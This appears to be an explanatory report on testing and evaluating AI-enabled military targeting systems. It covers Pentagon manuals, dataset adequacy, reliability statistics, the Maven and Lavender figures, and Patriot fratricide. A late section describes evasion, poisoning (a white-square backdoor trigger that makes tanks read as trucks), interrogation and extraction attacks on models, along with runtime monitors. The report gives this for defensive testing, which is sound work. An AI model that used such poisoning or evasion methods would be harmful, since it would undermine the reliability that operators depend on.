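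Developers can't train on pictures withheld for testing. They commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for this purpose, according to the guidebook. That is easy with a million pictures of trucks, but if a force has only 40 pictures of a new enemy vehicle, each one the testers keep may make the model slightly worse. Accepting that loss is usually better than fielding a model whose performance against the new vehicle nobody can measure.

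The independent test dataset must include new kinds of example as well as familiar ones. The manual calls the new ones out-of-distribution samples, and they are "for demonstrating robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". Without them, the military would deploy the invented recogniser with a 91% score from desert and woodland images, and would learn how it handles snow only once it was in use.

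This rule fits poorly with a common way of dividing data. In the guidebook, the department describes developers who split one collection into training, validation, test and independent test data, and advises them to verify that the parts are statistically similar. Similarity is right for the ordinary test dataset, but a random slice of a desert collection contains only desert, so someone has to collect or create pictures of other terrain for the independent test dataset.

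The new pictures can also be too unfamiliar. The department notes that testers may learn little when a model fails on very dissimilar data. The recogniser would probably fail on an X-ray of a tank, for example, but that failure would not matter to a commander. Testers should choose unfamiliar examples that the system could plausibly meet. They should report the results for familiar and unfamiliar pictures separately, because an overall score would again depend on the mix they chose.

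### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, used an experimental target-recognition program as an example of what unfamiliar data can reveal. The program had performed well under perfect conditions. At first, it worked with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Then it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

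Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, picked up by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep*, 2021). The 90% is therefore the program's estimate of its own accuracy on the new data, not its earlier accuracy, for which Simpson gave no figure.

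Simpson worried more about the program's false confidence than its low accuracy. The program assigned high confidence to its wrong answers too, so an operator who trusted only high-confidence detections would have had no warning of the errors. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy pilot, told Defense One that models become brittle when they train on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

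The evidence is thin because the figures come from a general's rough spoken summary, which gave no count of images and no description of the model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so testers would have to vary them one at a time to learn how much of the failure came from the angle. The program was also experimental and predates the recognisers of late 2026 by nearly five years, so its 25% does not indicate how accurate they are. It is still a clear case of a model whose confidence did not reflect a change in its input.

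### Two measures of adequacy

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to define criteria for when they have enough of the right data. It suggests two measures but sets no pass mark for either. One compares the test data with the training data to see how varied the test is. The other compares the test data with the operational environment by checking which combinations of features are present or missing.

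Suppose the developers trained the recogniser in the small example on woodland by day, woodland by night and snow by day, always in clear weather. Those pictures contain 7 of the 12 possible pairs of conditions. The four trials contain all 12, so 5 of the pairs in the test (42%) are new to the model: snow at night, and the four pairs that include fog. Researchers call this percentage set difference combinatorial coverage. Another measure, surprise adequacy, compares the model's internal activity on a test picture with its activity on the training pictures. The department still classes both measures as research topics in the guidebook.

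The comparison with the operational environment is more important and much harder. It requires data from the place where the force will fight, which may not exist before a war. Testers then have to compare their images with a forecast of the theatre. Parts of that forecast can be good, since weather records show how often a valley has fog and maps show where the forests are, but records can't predict what new camouflage an enemy will invent. The department acknowledges in the guidebook that metrics for this comparison are generally lacking, and that expert judgement will probably have to suffice until later tests produce results.

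A planning scenario can be wrong about where a system will be used, and testers may not notice the error if they build their data to match it. If planners expect a desert war, testers can build an independent test dataset that matches the scenario perfectly, but it will be the wrong dataset if the war starts in a forest. Using test data that differs greatly from the training data doesn't solve this either. Jungle pictures would be very different from a desert recogniser's training data, but testers would learn little from them about how it would perform in the Arctic.

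Testers can at least record which parts of the comparison come from data and which from assumptions. An approver could then see, for instance, that the share of foggy days came from weather records and the enemy's use of netting from an analyst's guess. Once real pictures arrive, as they did for Maven after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the testers would know which assumptions to check first.

### Filling gaps with synthetic data

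Where real pictures are missing, developers and testers can make synthetic ones by altering real pictures, blending several of them or generating new ones in a simulation. The manual allows synthetic data in both the training dataset and the independent test dataset.

A model learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, and the developers don't know in advance which patterns it will rely on. Synthetic snow is useful only if it shares those patterns with real snow. In the guidebook, the department suggests comparing real and synthetic pictures with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. If they vary in very different ways, the generator probably has a flaw. Testers should also watch for a model that does better on synthetic pictures than on real ones.

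A separate danger arises if the same simulator produces both the training and the independent test pictures. The model can then learn the simulator's version of snow, including its errors, and pass a test that contains the same errors. Even a few dozen real pictures of snow, kept only for testing, could reveal the problem.

Too many examples of one object in the training data can also cause a model to report that object where there is none. Developers call this "giraffing", after models that reported giraffes in pictures without any because they had been trained on so many. A military collection full of tanks could likewise lead a model to report tanks that aren't there, which is a more serious error.

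The Pentagon requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit the data behind an AI model for a specific use. When it published the guidebook in February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to do this. It expected testers to insist on accrediting the independent test data themselves.

### CDAO's frameworks and tools

Programmes don't have to invent all of this on their own. The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on testing AI and works with the Pentagon's developmental and operational test offices on common tools. Its test and evaluation frameworks, which the Department of Defense summarises in the guidebook, extend from the model alone to its use on a mission:

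- **Model:** Testers run the AI model by itself on data that developers set aside, and check its robustness and bias as well as its accuracy.
- **Systems integration:** Engineers add the model to the larger system in small steps. Testers check after each step that it still works, and that the parts are secure and compatible.
- **Human-systems integration:** Testers examine whether operators understand the system's limits and trust it only as far as its performance justifies. CDAO wants ordinary soldiers for this instead of engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.
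- **Operational testing:** Testers use realistic mission conditions, starting early in development and continuing after fielding.

A model that performs well when tested alone may perform worse as part of the whole system. For example, engineers might have to compress the hypothetical recogniser to fit a drone's small processor, which could make it less accurate. Under Manual 5000.101, evaluators should consider this effect.

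CDAO considers current test methods insufficient because they assume that a few test points can predict a system's performance. It has found no off-the-shelf way to measure whether an AI system's explanations help its operators. It also says simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under mission conditions, which is a problem for a programme that has to simulate the theatre it is preparing for.

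For the model and its data, CDAO provides software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Previously, Pentagon programmes had each built their own tools, which often didn't work together, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a page by one of the contractors. Several of the tools address problems that testers of the invented recogniser would face:

| Tool | What testers can do with it |
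|---|---|
| DataEval | Find duplicates, outliers and misleading correlations, and compare operational data with training data |
| RealLabel | Find pictures that may have the wrong label |
| Terminus | Split data into training, validation and test sets without favouring some subgroups |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Alter pictures in operationally realistic ways and see whether a vision model still works |
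| Explainable AI Toolkit | See which parts of a picture most influenced the model's answer |

OpenTeams, a software company, describes DataEval and the two open-source toolkits. RealLabel and Terminus appear in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). CDAO also offers RAVEN, a platform that packages open-source tools for organisations without their own AI infrastructure.

A misleading correlation arises, for example, if most of the tank pictures come from a sandy range and most of the truck pictures from a road. The recogniser may learn to distinguish sand from asphalt instead of tanks from trucks. It would do well on test pictures from the same places and fail when a tank drives down a road. DataEval could flag the correlation before training, and the Explainable AI Toolkit could show afterwards that the recogniser was using the ground to classify the pictures.

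Like the adequacy measures, the tools cannot account for conditions missing from the available data. DataEval can compare operational data with training data only if operational data exists. The Natural Robustness Toolkit can alter existing images, but it cannot show what an unseen enemy vehicle looks like.

### The February 2025 guidebook and the rules in force

Much of the guidebook's advice is about involving testers early. The Department of Defense wants testers to help divide the data and to secure access to it in the contract, since a developer may otherwise have no duty to hand it over. Developers should supply data cards, which record where the data came from, why and when it was collected, how developers changed it, and its known limits. Model cards do the same for the finished model.

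Testers should also find out what the developers told the model to maximise. The guidebook's example is a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the detection of attacks, the developers will train the detector to miss as few as possible, and it may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote the specification, because the developers would have met it.

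The department describes runtime assurance for models that remain unpredictable. Engineers install a simpler, more dependable model beside the main one, and a monitor continually decides which of them to use. The monitor can check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data, which could have been more useful than the confidence of the Air Force's missile recogniser. But testers must then also establish that the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, that it switches in time and that the simpler model can do the job.

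*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that Pentagon manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks give detailed advice. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow were already looking for contributors to a second version of the guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense published a companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), three months later.

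The 2024 manual and the February 2025 guidebook were apparently still in force in mid-2026. In June, Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no successor to the guidebook or to the instruction that the manual implements. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, treats the manual as current. CDAO still listed JATIC among its testing resources in July.

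Courtney points out that no binding standard governs how the services structure data cards or label their data. To check a navy model on the army's own independent test data, the army may first have to relabel the pictures, because one service's "armoured vehicle" may be another's "tank". Each service also sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence, so a model that satisfies air force testers does not automatically satisfy the navy's.

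In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's leadership has pushed for speed. In January 2026 the Secretary of War ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute, according to Courtney. A Pentagon manual requires the four datasets, so a programme in a hurry could try to have that requirement waived.

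## Calculating what test results say about field performance

An approver wants to know how a weapon will behave in future attacks, but testers can only report what it did in a limited number of trials. They can use a few short calculations to estimate future performance from those results. Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" without giving a number, so testers have to choose both the reliability they want to claim and how confident they want to be in that claim.

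### Counting trials without a failure

If a munition works in a share R of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. A munition that is 95% reliable has about a 60% chance of completing 10 trials without a failure, so ten successes are weak evidence that a munition is at least that reliable. Its chance of completing 59 trials without a failure is just under 5%, and a less reliable munition's chance is lower still. Testers who see 59 successes and no failures can therefore claim a reliability of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

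For any other claim, testers set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want, solve for n and round up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability claimed | Result of the formula at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 99% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need a run of trials without a failure, and the number of trials is roughly 3 divided by that rate. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 200 attacks hits something the operator did not intend, they would need 598 attacks in a row without such a hit.

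The confidence level is easy to misread as the probability that the munition is good. If a company submits 500 designs that are each 90% reliable, about one of them will pass all 59 trials by luck, and it will still be only 90% reliable.

A good design can also fail the test. A munition that is 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 trials. The documentation for reliability, a Python library for such calculations, warns that any failure during the test defeats the claim. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need 93 trials instead of 59 to support the same 95%. They can't keep adding trials after each failure until the design passes, because that gives a poor design extra chances.

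If engineers correct the fault, the count starts again. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes this practice for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in an emergency. The software that protects the British reactor Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000. Retraining a machine-learning model should restart the count too.

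Showing that a failure is very rare can take an impractical number of trials. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applies the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To show with the same confidence that no more than 1 in 100,000 attacks is unintended, a force would need about 300,000 trial attacks without an unintended one. No force will run that many, so a claim of this kind has to rest partly on simulation or on limits built into the weapon.

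### When the trials don't match the field

The formula depends on assumptions that are easier to meet in a nuclear plant than in a war. Bishop and Povyakalo take theirs from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The trials must be independent, and 59 passes over the same parked truck in one afternoon would not be. Testers must also notice every failure. In a simulated reactor emergency, the correct response is obviously to shut the reactor down, and on a test range, the testers know where the vehicles are. The system and the way it is used must also stay the same after testing, as Strigini (2025) points out about the RAND argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety.

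The standard also assumes that the mix of cases in the test is the same as in use. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what happens if it isn't. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five kinds of emergency, which supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. One kind is expected to make up only 0.2% of emergencies, so it gets 6 of the tests. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the same results support a rate of at most about 40 in 1,000, because only six tests cover about a tenth of the emergencies the system will face.

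Running 300 more tests of the neglected kind lowers the supported failure rate to about 2.2 in 1,000, which reverses most of the increase. With 300 more tests of every kind, or 1,500 in all, the original claim still holds as long as no kind's share rises by more than ten percentage points.

An enemy can shift the mix much further than that. If it can choose the condition for every engagement, a claim of 99% reliability requires 299 failure-free trials in each condition. That is 897 trials for desert, woodland and snow, and about 1.2 million for all 4,096 combinations in the earlier list of conditions. Testers therefore have to group conditions and assume that the system behaves similarly within each group.

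### Field accuracy as a weighted sum

A run without failures is a sensible goal for something that should almost never happen, such as an attack on a bus. The invented vehicle recogniser misses 5% of vehicles even in desert, so its testers need to estimate a rate instead. For any such rate, the value in the field is the sum over all conditions of each condition's share of use multiplied by the rate there:

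field accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

Each w is the share of field use in one condition, each a is the accuracy in that condition, and the shares add up to 100%. For the recogniser, "accuracy" means the share of vehicles it detects.

Before the force went north, its testers had measured 95% in desert and 75% in woodland. They could also have looked up that about half of the recogniser's use would be in snow. Writing s for the unknown detection rate in snow, they would have had:

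field accuracy = 0.10 × 95% + 0.40 × 75% + 0.50 × s = 39.5% + 0.50 × s

Since s can be anything from 0% to 100%, field accuracy is between 39.5% and 89.5%. The range is 50 points wide because half of the use is untested.

Wide bounds can still settle a decision. If the force requires 90% detection, the recogniser will fall short in the north even if it finds every vehicle in the snow. The testers could have told the commander this without any pictures of snow, even though the test score of 91% seemed to meet the requirement.

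Assumptions can also narrow the range. If the testers assume that the recogniser does no better in snow than in woodland, the upper limit drops to 77%. This assumption is plausible, but the testers should label it as an opinion in their report.

A few real pictures are more useful. Suppose the testers get 20 representative images of vehicles in snow and the recogniser detects 8 of the vehicles. With 95% confidence, its detection rate in snow is then between about 19% and 64%. If the other two rates are exact, this puts the field accuracy between 49% and 71%, a range less than half as wide as it was without the pictures. With 100 pictures and 40 detections, the field accuracy range narrows to between 55% and 65%.

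### Reweighting the results

If testers have results for every condition but in the wrong proportions, they can correct the score without new trials. They weight each result by its condition's share of field use divided by that condition's share of the test.

Suppose the recogniser scored 95% on 800 desert images and 75% on 200 woodland images, or 91% overall. The force then sends it to a region that is 30% desert and 70% woodland. Matching the test to that region means weighting each desert result by 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 and each woodland result by 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. The score falls to 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81%.

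The corrected score is less precise because it depends heavily on the 200 woodland images. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest picturing this loss as discarding tests until the remaining ones fit the new mix. Here the testers would keep all 200 woodland images but only 86 of the desert ones, so the 1,000 images would count as about 286.

Reweighting gives the right answer if the accuracy within each condition is the same in the test as in the field. The accuracy can differ when the conditions are broad. If the test images of woodland show bare birches and the region has dense spruce, the 75% accuracy figure is wrong for that region, even though the weight for "woodland" is correct. Testers also need to know the field mix, and they can report a range of scores when they are unsure of it. In this example, a woodland share between 60% and 80% gives a score between 83% and 79%, so a forecast error within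 that range would matter little.

The same method works for label shift, with weights for tanks and trucks instead of terrains. It fails for concept shift, because a result marked correct under the old labels may now be an error, which reweighting cannot fix.

It also fails for an untested condition. The weight for snow would be 0.50 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there are no snow results to multiply by it. The problem can be easy to miss if testers leave out snow and rescale the rest of the northern mix to 100%. They then get 20% desert and 80% woodland, and a score of 79%. That looks like a corrected result, but it is right only if the recogniser also detects 79% of vehicles in snow. Its real field score in the example is 59.5%.

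### Estimating accuracy without labels

Early in a deployment, a force may have thousands of pictures from the new theatre and nobody to label them. Testers would find it very useful to be able to work out an AI system's accuracy from these pictures alone.

Domain adaptation is the study of models that developers train in one setting and use in another. Its best-known theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. They proved that a model's error rate in the field is at most the sum of three quantities:

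- the model's error rate in the original setting
- a measure of how far apart the inputs in the two settings are
- the combined error, over both settings, of the best single model of the same type

Testers can estimate the distance without labels. Roughly, they train a second model to tell test pictures from field pictures, and the more easily it succeeds, the further apart the two sets are. But the last quantity depends on the correct labels in the field. If an ally's T-72s look exactly like the enemy's, the distance between the pictures may be zero, yet no single model can label the tank correctly in both the test and the field. Testers who rely on the distance alone would miss this. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, and for large neural networks that limit is often too high to be useful.

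*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves the same point for models that return a set of possible labels instead of one. Without an assumption linking the test to the field, more unlabelled images give testers more information about the inputs but cannot reveal the right answers. A thousand images of white mounds might show trucks under snow or decoys under snow, and any method that uses only the images must give the same estimate in both cases. Testers can still get guarantees if they can assume, for example, that the shift is purely a covariate shift or purely a label shift.

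In practice, researchers look for clues in the model's behaviour, such as its average confidence, how often several models agree, or whether the mix of predicted labels has changed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that such methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions are biased under distribution shift. By Defense One's figures, a tester who relied on the confidence of the Air Force's missile recogniser would have overestimated its accuracy by 65 percentage points.

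That case is extreme, but the direction is common. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier findings that distribution shift makes confidence scores less trustworthy, even where accuracy partly holds up, and also worsens accuracy estimates based on those scores. Larger models with more training data tend to do better on both counts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization* addresses the problem by adding a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This could help with ordinary photographs, but such a model may have been trained on few infrared images of camouflaged vehicles.

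*ODD* (2025) presents an estimate that accounts for the overlap between old and new data, and *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict performance without any data from the new conditions. Any such method still needs an assumption about how the test relates to the field. For a weapon, an estimate made without labelled field data is best used as a reason to investigate. A hundred labelled pictures from the theatre would be better evidence for approving it.

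### The Maven figures

Maven's 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and its much lower score in snow come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Later articles disagree about what the numbers measured. Air Force Times, in a 2026 article, attributes them to Pentagon data. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) and the newsletter item *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describe them in other ways:

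| Account | What the 60% covers | Result in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Times | Objects, overall | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |
| Brennan Center | Tanks in good weather | 30% in snow |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Objects, in tests | Lower outside deserts, with no figure |

The difference matters because an overall score is a weighted sum of the scores in each condition. If 60% is Maven's overall score and a third of the test images showed snow, Maven must have scored 75% on the rest, and a commander in a dry country would expect 75%. If 60% is the score in good weather, the same commander would expect only 60%.

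None of the three accounts gives the number of images or states whether the analysts and Maven saw the same ones. The gap between 60% and 84% could easily be luck if the analysts and Maven were each tested on 20 images, but not if they were each tested on several hundred.

If the comparison was fair and large enough, it suggests that replacing the analysts with that version of Maven would have raised the share of wrong identifications from 16% to 40%. It doesn't show how well analysts do with Maven's help, which is how the military uses the system. The snow figure is good evidence that Maven's score did not hold in winter, though there is no matching figure for analysts.

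The figures also leave out false alarms. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia. The share of detections that are wrong is separate from the share of real objects that a system identifies, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Finally, the figures are about recognition algorithms, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* separates from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff combine many kinds of data and plan strikes. A target can be wrong even when no algorithm has misread an image. In February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times relays a CNN report, based on preliminary findings, that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A test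 of how well Maven recognises tanks would not have revealed that danger.

### The Lavender sample check

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to a passage of the investigation reproduced by iSideWith, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists about two weeks into the war.

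The Israeli military disputes the account of how it used the system. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions on what to bomb. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Fortune (2024) and Longreads (2024) relay the same investigation's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently.

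As reported, the check had a sound basic design. A random sample lets testers draw conclusions about the list it came from, and several hundred cases are enough for a useful estimate. If 270 out of 300 were correct, for example, the 95% range would be about 86% to 93%. On a list of 10,000 people, Lavender would then have wrongly marked roughly 700 to 1,400, and the precision of the estimate doesn't determine whether that many errors is acceptable.

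The result depends on how the checkers decided who belonged to Hamas. If they used the same intelligence as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes and counted them as correct answers. The result also depends on what counts as affiliation, because Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, according to the investigation as quoted by Longreads. And the sample contained only people Lavender selected, so it couldn't show how many Hamas members the system missed.

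The 90% applies to the list as it stood when the staff drew the sample. Suppose the army later lowered the score at which Lavender marks someone, to get more targets. If the first 10,000 names were 90% correct and the next 10,000 only 70%, the combined list would be 80% correct. The original sample would not show the drop, so the staff would have to draw a new sample after every such change.

The military's reply concerns how many of Lavender's errors people caught before a strike, which the sample check did not measure. Longreads quotes a source in the investigation who described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was male. If that was typical, the review could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man with no link to Hamas. If reviewers did more, as the military's position implies, the error rate among the people the military attacked could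 be well below 10%. To find out, investigators would need a sample of the reviewers' decisions, including the names they rejected and their reasons.

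## Trials of the whole system with operators and an opposing force

Testers can score a vehicle recogniser on thousands of stored pictures in an afternoon. But the vehicles in those pictures don't drive away, nobody jams the radio link, and no tired operator has to decide what to do next. Suppose the invented loitering munition is in "confirm" mode over a desert, and each step works at the following rate, provided that the steps before it have worked:

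- The camera points at the tank: 90%
- The recogniser detects it: 95%
- The picture reaches the operator: 90%
- The operator confirms the target in time: 80%
- The munition hits: 85%

The chance that all five steps work is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 52%. If an enemy jams the radio so that only half the pictures get through, the chance drops to 29%, even though the recogniser still scores 95%.

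Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. Testers usually work up to this in stages. The later stages are more like war, but each trial costs more and carries more risk, so testers can run fewer of them.

### Connecting the model to the system

Engineers start by connecting the recogniser to the real camera, computer and radio. They can play recorded video into this hardware on a workbench hundreds of times a night without endangering anyone. They might find that the drone's small computer takes half a second to process each picture. In that time, a truck driving at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres, which could be enough for the munition to miss.

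A system may contain several models, and the Department of Defense requires testers to consider their combined results. If one model mistakes a truck for a tank in a single frame, another that tracks objects may keep the wrong label on the truck for the next minute. The department also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so testers need to record which version they ran.

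Recorded video doesn't respond to the system. If the software steers the drone left, the video continues as before, so engineers need a simulator or a real flight to test such decisions.

### Simulation checked against live results

Pentagon testers distinguish between live, virtual and constructive trials. In a live trial, real people use real equipment. In a virtual trial, they use simulators, and in a constructive trial the people are simulated too. Testers can also mix the three, for example by flying a real drone whose software receives data about 50 simulated tanks.

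Simulation is most useful for conditions that are rare, dangerous or impossible to stage. Testers of the F-35 fighter couldn't reproduce dense enemy air defences on an open-air range, so they used a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment to learn how the aircraft would cope. Raymond O'Toole, then acting head of the Pentagon's operational test office (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E), wrote in the *Director’s Introduction* to its annual report, published in early 2025, that the simulator made adequate testing possible. He added that the Pentagon has to keep checking such models against live data.

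To make that check, testers run the same scenario in the simulator and on a range. Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will find 80% of tanks under netting, but it finds only 11 out of 20 in live trials. If the prediction were right, the munition would do this badly only about 1% of the time, so the simulator is probably too optimistic. If the munition finds 14 out of 20, the result fits the prediction, but also any true rate between about 46% and 88%. Twenty live trials can therefore reveal a large error in the simulator, but they provide only weak evidence that it is accurate, and little evidence about conditions far from those on the range.

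Simulating the enemy is harder still. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report published in March 2026. Rival states also develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. For autonomous systems, DOT&E recommends investing in a credible "synthetic range" where testers could run a system's real software and hardware in simulated combat conditions.

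### Measuring the operators

In live trials, ordinary crews use the system outdoors. The Department of Defense requires testers to examine the crew as well as the machine, and the manual's measures include:

- how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance limits
- whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm
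- how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds
- whether users have enough confidence in the system, and whether their instructions are good enough

Testers can measure how well operators predict the system's behavior by pausing a trial and asking them what the system will do next. They can also change the conditions without warning, for instance by sending a drone into smoke, and record whether operators notice that the system has left its tested conditions and how quickly they react.

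Testers also need to count both the wrong attacks that the crew approves and the right ones that it rejects. If they counted only the mistakes that the crew caught, a crew that rejected every attack would get a perfect score. Suppose the munition proposes 100 attacks, and testers know that 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The crew rejects 15 of the wrong ones, but also 8 of the right ones. That leaves 77 attacks, of which 5 (about 6%) are wrong, compared with 20% without the crew.

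This result may be better than crews would achieve in the field, because a crew that sees a wrong proposal every few minutes stays alert, and in the field there may be only one a week. Testers could plant mistakes as rarely as they occur in the field, but they would then need far more hours to see how the crew handles even 20 of them. A sensible compromise is to run most trials with many planted mistakes and a few long trials with hardly any, and to report the two sets of results separately.

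DOT&E, the operational test office, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. The manual also provides for physiological measurements.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three crew members. The system had misclassified both aircraft as missiles. Patriot didn't use machine learning, but its software classified targets and could engage them automatically, so its crews had much the same job as people who supervise an AI weapon today.

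In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews ran the system largely in automatic mode and had been trained to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to examine each target. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. This is an extreme case of label shift, a change in how common each type of target is. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate per aircraft could lead to deaths.

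Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000. Testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistaken attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, and no test programme can afford so many. But a few days of trials with hundreds of friendly aircraft and hardly any missiles could have shown how crews behave when almost everything on their screens is friendly.

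Besides the missing test conditions, the board found that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, a problem already seen in training exercises. More realistic trials would not have helped with this fault, because the military knew about it and hadn't fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control over the system's main actions.

### An opposing force that adapts

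In many trials, soldiers play the enemy. If they follow a script, testers can repeat the same situation and estimate a success rate. If they act freely, they can adapt, for example by hiding their tanks under netting on the second day because the drone found them on the first. Free play is closer to the "adaptive adversaries" of Directive 3000.09, but no two trials are the same, so testers can't simply average the results. Testers do best to use scripted trials to estimate success rates and free play to look for failures nobody had thought of.

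Safety and equipment limit how realistic the opposing force can be. Strong jamming can disrupt nearby civilian radio users, and testers can't fire live munitions at vehicles with people inside. In its chapter on resources, DOT&E asks for more jammers and for movable mock-ups of enemy air defence vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. It also recommends investing in test areas where several uncrewed systems can operate safely on allocated radio frequencies.

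### Attacks on the AI itself

An enemy can also attack the model or its data. The Department of Defense requires testers to include four such attacks in live-fire testing, the part of testing that deals with a system's lethality and its ability to survive attack:

| Attack | What the enemy does | How testers can try it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes how a vehicle looks so that the model misreads it | Paint patterns on real vehicles and fly past them |
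| Poisoning | Slips false examples into the training data | Train a copy of the model on data with planted examples |
| Interrogation | Sends the system many inputs to learn how it responds | Give a test team a "captured" munition to experiment with |
| Extraction | Rebuilds the model, or recovers its training data, from its answers | Build a copy from the answers and use it to design evasion patterns |

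"Extraction" in the last row has its usual meaning in security research. The department defines it in the manual's glossary as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is an ordinary use of AI. A test team that took this definition literally could overlook the attack.

Poisoning is particularly hard to find with ordinary tests. Suppose an enemy slips pictures of tanks with a white square on the turret into the training data, all labelled "truck". The trained model may score as well as before on tests with normal tanks. Only a tester who thinks to try white squares, or who checks where the training pictures came from, would discover the problem.

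To test whether an enemy could evade detection, testers can digitally add paint patterns to stored pictures and try thousands in a night. Many patterns that work on a computer fail outdoors, because real paint gets dirty and a drone sees it from changing angles. Testers can use the computer to find the few patterns that fool the model best, then paint those. They should also report how much the attacking team knew, because a team with full access to the model shows the worst case, while a real enemy may have only wreckage to study.

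An enemy who breaks into the computer that stores the model doesn't need to fool the camera. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) covers cyber tests during development. It requires teams independent of the developers to run trials using the methods of real attackers. These trials must also include slow and interrupted connections, and they don't replace operational tests.

### What the September 2025 guidebook adds

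The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically, such as drones and uncrewed boats, but not decision-aid software such as Maven. The department argues that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers. It concedes that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are neither comprehensive nor mature. It recommends methods including runtime assurance, cognitive instrumentation and task-based certification.

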